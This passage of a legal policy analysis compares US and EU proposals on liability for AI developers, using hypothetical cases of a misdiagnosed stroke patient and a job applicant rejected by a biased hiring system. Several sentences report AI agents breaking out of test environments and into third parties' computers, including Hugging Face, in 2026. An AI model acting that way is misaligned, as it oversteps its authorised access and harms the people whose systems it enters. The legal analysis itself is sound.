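Even a savings clause may not be enough to protect injury claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a car without an airbag lost 5–4, although the statute preserved common-law claims. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the majority thought a verdict requiring airbags would defeat that policy. A careful drafter would therefore preserve injury claims and add that federal approval is not a defence to them.

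In 2025, a House budget bill would have overridden state law much more broadly, by stopping states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. PYMNTS reports that the ban covered "legal impediments" concerning design, performance, liability and documentation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The RISE Act would leave states free to regulate how developers design AI but would take away some patients' claims when the design injures them.

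### The White House recommendations

In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for federal legislation, which Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* calls the National AI Legislative Framework. The White House asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI and to stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. States could still enforce general laws against developers, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

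The recommendation's effect on misuse depends on what "penalise" means. If it covers only fines, a woman whose ex-boyfriend used an image generator to make sexual deepfakes of her could still sue the developer. If it also covers damages, her claim might fail even if the developer had ignored thousands of warnings. The rule would then resemble the gun makers' statute without its exceptions, or El Salvador's clause on misuse without its condition of reasonable efforts. The exception for general laws suggests that "penalise" covers only fines, but Congress would have to say so in the statute.

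The recommendation would not affect the stroke patient's claim on either reading, because no third party did anything unlawful. It would also have little bearing on an agent that breaks into a computer system without anyone telling it to.

The administration has since spoken more favourably of lawsuits. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. That position is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the March recommendation, because lawsuits cannot replace regulation if Congress also takes them away.

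### The three-year override and its savings clause

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would not affect common-law remedies, general state laws, or rules on how companies deploy, distribute, offer or use AI.

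The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that product liability claims would survive, along with laws on civil rights, workplaces, privacy and child sexual abuse material. The stroke patient could still sue, but she might lose information she could have used before suing. The draft would displace a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish summaries of their training data. If the triage system used a generative model, such a summary might have shown her lawyers that the data included few younger patients. Once her case began, a judge could still order the developer to produce the data.

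The savings clause may not protect new claims that state legislatures create. Suppose Illinois passed a statute making model developers strictly liable for unsafe training methods. Developers would argue that the statute specifically regulates development and that a new statutory claim is not a common-law remedy. Illinois could answer that the statute concerns injuries from deployed products. Congress could settle the question by extending the savings clause to state statutory claims for personal injury.

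The draft would move the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois safety laws to the federal level. Trahan's office says it would "federalize" them, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. Some of the federal duties would be stronger. Companies with revenue above $500 million would need outside bodies licensed by CAISI to continually assess whether their measures against catastrophic risks were adequate. They could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation, whereas Illinois can impose at most $1 million for a first violation, however long it lasts. State attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government.

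Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the draft, saying that it turned the floor of state AI law into a ceiling. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it a proposal "Big Tech is celebrating", but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that some industry groups also opposed it.

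In July the sponsors introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risks. This is narrower than a standard for all of model development.

### A federal duty of care

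In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill but had not published its text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

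Whether a duty of care would help victims depends on who can enforce it. If only the government could enforce it and the bill also displaced state injury claims, victims would be worse off than they are now. If the bill preserved those claims, a victim could sue under state law and cite the breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence.

The power to block models creates a further risk for claimants. If the government tests a model and allows its release, and the model then helps cause a disaster, the company would cite *Geier* and argue that a jury cannot find the model unsafe when the government allowed it. This argument would be weaker if officials had only not objected than if they had formally approved the design. Congress could remove the doubt by providing that permission to release a model has no effect on liability.

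Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that he might hold another. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially passed.

### Proposals to widen liability

Trahan also wants to make it easier to sue developers. On 7 October 2026 she released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc explains that it would hold developers responsible for harm caused by their AI agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

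If an agent breaks into the computers of one of those third parties during a test, say a clinic, the clinic may be unable to show the intent that the hacking law requires. To win a negligence suit, it would have to prove what the developer did wrong. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois bill, sees a gap in current law because an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and possibly nobody would be liable. The CLAIM Act would address this by removing the need to prove fault.

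Strict liability is harsh on a developer that did everything right, and it might lead a small company to stop offering agents. But a developer can include the expected cost of accidents in its price or buy insurance, while the clinic never agreed to take the risk. A more lenient bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

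The AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), would also cover ordinary injuries. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate with Hawley, a Republican, on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), claimants could rely on defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or strict liability. A company that used a system could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without authorisation, but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent.

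This reverses the RISE Act's approach. Under Lummis's bill, the melanoma patient would seek payment from his dermatologist, while under Durbin's he would usually seek it from the developer, which knows how the product works and can spread the cost over all its customers. The AI LEAD Act would also restrict contract terms that unfairly limit liability, and require foreign developers to appoint a U.S. agent whom victims could serve with a lawsuit. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could provide stronger protection.

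A third kind of proposal would remove an existing defence. In December 2025 Durbin and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. Repeal would end the argument that Section 230 protects a chatbot's own words, but it would not give anyone a new claim. A bereaved family would still have to prove that the chatbot's design caused the death. The two-year delay is supposed to push Congress and the industry to agree on a replacement. If they failed, sites that host other people's posts would also lose their protection.

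Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, combined several of these ideas in a discussion draft in March 2026. The Office of Senator Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a sunset for Section 230 and a duty for developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to "users". That word could exclude the stroke patient, because the user of the triage system was the hospital. The draft would also override some state AI rules, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft expressly lets states offer greater protection and that its general savings clause may leave them substantial room to regulate.

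| Proposal | Effect on injury claims | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Bars many claims against developers over professional use | Introduced; not enacted |
| White House recommendations | Might bar some claims over misuse | Recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act | Saves common-law claims | Discussion draft; one part introduced as the FRONTIER Act |
| Senate duty of care | Depends on the final text | Not enacted; no text published by mid-September |
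| CLAIM Act | Adds liability without fault for harm by agents | Discussion draft |
| AI LEAD Act | Adds a federal product liability claim | Introduced; not enacted |
| Section 230 repeal | Removes a defence after two years | Introduced; not enacted |
| Blackburn's draft | Adds a duty of care and ends Section 230 | Discussion draft |

### Does a national market need national immunity?

The case for uniform federal rules is strongest for reporting and audits. A developer releases the same model everywhere but normally has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in Illinois and 15 days in California. Reconciling such rules takes up lawyers' time without making anyone safer. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also argue that detailed requirements should fall on the few largest developers, so that smaller firms can focus on building products. Congress can reasonably set uniform rules for reporting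 and audits if they are at least as protective as the state laws they replace.

Injury law is different because the states' negligence laws, though they differ in many details, mostly require the same reasonable care. Car makers sell the same models in every state under these laws, and an AI developer that tests its product properly for a patient in Ohio has also tested it for one in Texas. Uniformity alone is no reason to choose immunity, because Congress could instead create uniform federal liability, and the AI LEAD Act would come close to doing so.

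Lummis's bill relies on a separate argument, that uncertainty about liability discourages professionals from using helpful AI. This is plausible, and slow adoption can hurt patients too if a product finds cancers that doctors miss. But a clear rule that developers pay for harm caused by defective products would also reduce the uncertainty, and doctors would probably prefer it. The disclosure requirements are the most useful part of the bill, and Congress could adopt them without the immunity.

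### Applying the six questions

| Question | RISE Act | Three-year override in the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Includes missed diagnoses, unsafe buildings and wrongful imprisonment | Displaces some rules meant to prevent serious harm |
| Remaining channels | Malpractice claims, claims for recklessness or fraud, prosecutors, some regulators | Injury claims, general laws, and federal and state enforcement |
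| Facts | Published documents; internal records are harder to get if the court dismisses the claim early | Court-ordered disclosure and federal audits; some state disclosures end |
| Reparation | From the professional or insurer, if the professional was at fault | Existing claims continue |
| Justification and fault | Encourages disclosure and adoption; excuses negligence with no end date | Seeks uniform rules; expires after three years and excuses no negligence that injures someone |
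| Practice | Untested | Depends on funding for CAISI and on how courts read the savings clause |

The RISE Act would restrict victims' remedies. It would leave the melanoma patient whose dermatologist was careful with no remedy, because the developer, the only party at fault, would be immune. Prosecutors and the FDA would keep their powers over medical products, so a developer of diagnostic software would not have impunity. The result could be worse in fields without such a regulator. If legal research software caused a defence lawyer to miss a crucial precedent and an innocent client went to prison, the client could sue the lawyer for carelessness. But if the lawyer had been careful, there might be no proceeding in which the developer had to answer for its negligence, and it would then have impunity.

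Lummis could fix much of this by limiting the immunity to claims that the developer failed to warn the patient directly, as the rule for drugs does. Alternatively, developers that wanted the wider immunity could pay into a fund for clients injured when no professional was at fault, and an independent body could investigate those cases.

The three-year override is compatible with human rights standards because it keeps the victim's claim, the court's power to order disclosure and the regulators' ability to act. This conclusion depends on the savings clause, because without it a developer could cite *Riegel* to argue that a verdict about how it trained its model is a state regulation of AI development.

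## The European Union: a withdrawn AI liability law and a new product liability law

The European Union has no counterpart to the RISE Act or the Illinois immunity bill. Critics there complain that in 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, withdrew a proposal that would have helped people prove a case against an AI company. The withdrawal took away nobody's right to sue, but a victim who cannot get the evidence may still lose. A separate law on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, closes much of this gap for people whom AI physically injures but does little for people whom AI treats unfairly.

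### What the withdrawn proposal would have done

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. A directive sets a goal that each member state must reach through its own legislation. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, this one would have covered fault-based claims made outside a contract, such as negligence suits. It would have set new rules of evidence for existing claims without creating any new ones.

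Under the withdrawn proposal, a court could have ordered the developer or user of a high-risk AI system to hand over evidence about it. "High-risk" is a category in the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, that includes systems that screen job applicants or sort emergency patients. The claimant would first have had to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. Judges would have protected trade secrets and limited disclosure to what was necessary, according to the European Parliament's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)*. If a company withheld the evidence, a presumption of non-compliance would have applied, according to EU Law Analysis (2023). The court would have assumed that the company had broken its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

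The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), a victim would have had to show that someone had breached a relevant obligation and that a causal link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely. The court could then have presumed that the breach caused the damage. Suppose the developer of a hiring system never checked its training data for bias. A rejected applicant would normally have to prove that this omission caused his rejection, although he cannot look inside the model. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed that it did, and the developer could have rebutted this by showing that the applicant lacked a required qualification.

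He would still have had to prove the omission itself. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, objected in 2022 that consumers could hardly prove fault in such opaque systems. In 2023 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, wanted the new rules of evidence to help victims of all AI systems, whatever their risk category. The technology industry instead pushed for simpler regulation, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*.

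### Why the Commission gave up

On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American pressure may have played a part, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, national governments had shown little interest in it, partly because the EU was extending its product liability law to software anyway. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The German conservative Axel Voss disagreed, because he thought product liability law left enough "loopholes" to justify a second directive.

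Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have produced fragmented rules across the member states (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)). This reason is odd, because fault claims now depend entirely on 27 national systems. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025 with a notice in the EU's Official Journal (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025)).

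The argument resumed after AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Swedish centre-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Virkkunen had taken the same view at a summit in Dublin the week before (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, answered that fines punish a company without compensating anyone (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The AI Act gives an injured person no claim for damages, so she has to bring one under other laws.

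### Strict liability for software

For physical injuries, that law will usually be the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive that left lawyers arguing over whether software was a product. The new directive counts apps, cloud services and AI systems as products and treats their developers as manufacturers. It covers products that companies first sell or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules. If a company substantially changes an older system through an update, the updated system apparently counts as a new product, so the new rules should apply.

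Liability is strict, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in its documentation, whereas under the RISE Act, publishing a system's limitations would help the developer qualify for immunity. A developer that designs a system able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It also remains liable for defects introduced by its own updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

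Two further rules conflict with the shields in other countries. First, a third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective, so a company whose weak security let a hacker in must still compensate the victim in full. Second, neither member states nor contracts may limit or exclude this liability. The 1985 directive allowed caps, and Germany set one at €85 million, but the new directive forbids them. A member state would therefore breach EU law if it applied El Salvador's exemptions, or the Illinois immunity for large disasters, to these claims.

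It is less clear whether the directive covers bad advice from a chatbot, because it excludes "information" from its definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a woman who had a toxic reaction after following a health tip in an Austrian newspaper. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company would cite that case. A chatbot user could reply that a newspaper prints what a columnist wrote, while the chatbot's software produced the dangerous sentence by running as designed, and that the directive mentions damage caused by a program's "execution". The user's argument seems better, but no court has ruled on it.

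### Getting the evidence

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court must, at her request, order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The company may have to compile new documents from its records, and the judge can order it to present them in an understandable form. Judges must keep disclosure proportionate and can restrict who reads trade secrets. This is a large change in Germany, where parties to a lawsuit have rarely had to disclose their own documents, and the *PLD implementation tracker* calls it "particularly challenging" for German law.

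The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- It obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the product was defective and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes causation. If a case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or a causal link, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

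The new product liability law gives injured people most of what the withdrawn proposal offered, and they do not have to prove fault. They have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Claims expire ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### When the developer is outside the Union

Many developers are American, so the directive also lets the injured person sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, an agent it appoints in the EU to deal with regulators. If there is neither, she can sue the firm that stores and ships the product. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The same applies to an online marketplace that led buyers to think it was the seller.

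These rules suit physical goods better than cloud software, which is not stored in a warehouse. For cloud software, the authorised representative therefore matters most. Foreign makers of medical devices must already appoint one, and the AI Act puts a similar duty on foreign developers of high-risk systems. But a representative may be a small firm with few assets, and the directive does not require anyone to carry insurance. A patient who can find no one to sue except the American developer may win in a German court and then have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

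### Which countries are ready

By September 2026, three of the 27 member states had put the directive into national law, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026), which described some of the others as close to "radio silence". Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists the three as Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia, and lists twelve more with draft legislation, including Italy, Poland and the Netherlands. France was on neither list. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law, which was published on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

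Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, because the Court of Justice has long held that directives alone do not bind private parties. An Austrian patient, for example, would have to sue under her country's 1988 statute, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. If she lost because Austria was late, she could seek compensation from the Austrian state under the 1991 *Francovich* ruling, but that would require a second lawsuit.

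### Defences and gaps

A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. If a journal had already reported that triage systems miss strokes in younger patients, the developer could not excuse itself by saying that its engineers had not read the article. It also could not excuse itself by saying that nobody understands why the model missed those strokes, since a test on younger patients would have revealed that it did. The defence might succeed if no known test could have exposed the failure. While the developer can still update the system, it apparently has to keep up with new knowledge.

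Member states can remove this defence for certain types of product, or keep an existing rule that excludes it. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely under the old directive. Hungary has adopted it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. The directive also excuses a defect that the law made unavoidable. This exemption is much narrower than the protection in California's original certification bill, because meeting official standards alone does not protect anyone under the directive.

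Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a free diagnostic model is therefore exempt. If a company builds that model into a product and sells it, the company is liable for the model's defects, so an injured patient can still sue the company. Software supplied in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial. Januschewsky doubts that a business could use the exemption for a free tool on its own website, and that doubt seems right. The exemption leaves a gap mainly when a hospital uses the university's model directly, because the patient would then usually need to prove that the hospital had been careless.

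The kinds of harm the directive leaves out matter more. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable under the directive if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. To recover that money, the customer would have to rely on the contract or prove fault.

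The directive also largely excludes property and data used for business, so it would have done little for the companies that AI agents broke into during tests in 2026. The developers might also have had a complete defence, because the agents may not have been on the market. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that Sam Altman later suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Van Sparrentak's demand for rules on testing addresses the same gap.

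### A patient sent home with a stroke

Suppose a German hospital buys the triage system in 2027 from a company in Texas. The system sends home a 38-year-old woman who is having a stroke. Her care and lost pay will cost €4.2 million.

Her best claim is against the Texan company and its authorised representative in the EU. She asks for test results broken down by age. If the company does not produce them, the court presumes a defect. If the results show that the system missed strokes in younger patients, she can argue that it failed at its purpose. The company's strongest defence would be that she may have arrived too late, since the main stroke treatments work only within hours. The presumption of causation would help her, but a neurologist's evidence could rebut it. If she wins, the company owes her compensation for all her financial losses, plus damages for pain and suffering under German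 law. Her health insurer would probably pay for the treatment first and recover that money from the company. EU law requires medical device makers to have financial cover for such claims.

The patient can also sue the hospital if a careful doctor would have overruled the system. Data protection law entitles her to a copy of her records, including the system's score. She can get damages under that law only for harm caused by a breach of data protection rules, so it is more useful for evidence. The authorities that supervise medical devices and AI can investigate the system or take it off the market if she complains. Prosecutors can investigate individuals for negligent injury, but neither they nor the authorities will pay for her care.

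### An applicant rejected because of ethnicity

A man with a Turkish name applies for a job in Cologne that pays €3,500 a month. The employer scores applicants with an American company's system and interviews only those who score above 60. He scores 31, because the system learned from past hiring decisions to mark down people with names like his.

He has no product liability claim unless the rejection caused a recognised psychological illness, which would be hard to prove. His main claim is against the employer, under the German law that implements the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000. If he presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. It does not matter that the employer did not know what the software was doing. If he would not have got the job anyway, German law limits his compensation to three months' pay, or €10,500. If he was the best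 candidate, he can also claim for lost earnings.

The applicant in Cologne has difficulty finding those facts because he knows only that he got a rejection letter. Germany has also traditionally given people in his position only two months to make a claim. In 2012 the Court of Justice decided the case of Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It held that she had no right to see the successful applicant's file, but that a court could count the employer's refusal to give any information as evidence of discrimination.

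Data protection law can help in part. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision when a bank relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning should cover a hiring score that the employer always follows. In 2025 the Court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the machine used their data. If the employer or developer broke these rules, the person affected can claim compensation for distress, however minor, and the company must prove that it was not responsible. Regulators can also fine the company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

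The AI Act should eventually help as well. It lets anyone complain to the supervising authority, gives people an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, and lets equality bodies obtain a company's documentation. Parliament approved changes to the Act in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The changes postponed the main duties for hiring systems to December 2027. Until then, he can probably enforce little of the Act.

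| Route | Patient | Applicant | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Against the developer or its EU representative | Almost never | Yes, without a cap |
| General fault law or contract | Against the hospital or developer | Against the developer, with difficulty | Yes, if he or she proves fault |
| Equality law | Not relevant here | Against the employer | Yes, often a few months' pay |
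| Data protection law | Mainly for records | For an explanation and damages | Yes, for harm from a breach |
| AI Act complaint | Possible | Possible, mostly from December 2027 | No |

The withdrawn proposal would have made a difference to him under general fault law. Without it, he could try to sue the American developer for carelessly building a biased system, but he would have to prove both the carelessness and its effect on his score, with no special right to the developer's files. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, observe that EU law has no general civil liability regime for AI. With perhaps €10,500 at stake, no sensible lawyer would take the case against the developer. The employer would pay, and the developer could go on selling the system to others.

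### Content that users post

Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a hosting service such as a social network is not liable for an illegal post if it did not know about the post and removed it promptly on finding out. Courts can still order it to take material down. Section 230 does not make protection depend on what the service knew or whether it removed the post. Under the European rule, AOL would probably have lost its exemption for any post it left up after Kenneth Zeran complained. The rule does not require a service to monitor everything its users post, so it preserves much of what Congress wanted to protect in 1996 while leaving a victim a way to make the company responsible. It covers only information that a user provides, so it should not cover sentences or images that a company's own model composes.

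### The six questions

Both examples involve serious harm, to health in one and to equality in the other. The withdrawal and the new directive both leave the ordinary courts open and regulators' powers intact. But the patient can obtain the developer's test records through the court, while the applicant has to build his case from the answers to data protection requests and information from an employer who may not understand the software. States must publish final appeal judgments in product liability cases, so later victims can learn from them, although settlements can remain secret.

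For physical injuries, the new directive is compatible with human rights standards. The defence for undiscoverable defects may leave some patients without damages, but the developer must first disclose its files and prove that the defence applies, and human rights law does not demand strict liability. Encouraging research is a good reason to exempt non-commercial open-source software, particularly as companies that sell it remain liable. The directive's weaknesses are practical. Few states were ready in time, a foreign developer's representative may have no money, and no court has yet applied the rules.

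Without the directive, the applicant still has a remedy against his employer, but his remedy against the developer is restricted. The developer does not have impunity, because a negligence claim remains possible and a data protection authority may be able to investigate and fine it. But nobody is likely to make it explain why its system rejected people with Turkish names if its own processing of personal data was lawful, the AI Act's duties have not yet started and the claim is too small to pursue. All EU states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Strasbourg court's ruling in *Z* suggests that they should focus more on whether the remaining remedies work than on which statute is missing. Lawmakers could do most of what is needed without reviving the whole proposal, by giving people with discrimination claims the same access to a developer's records that injured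 patients now get.
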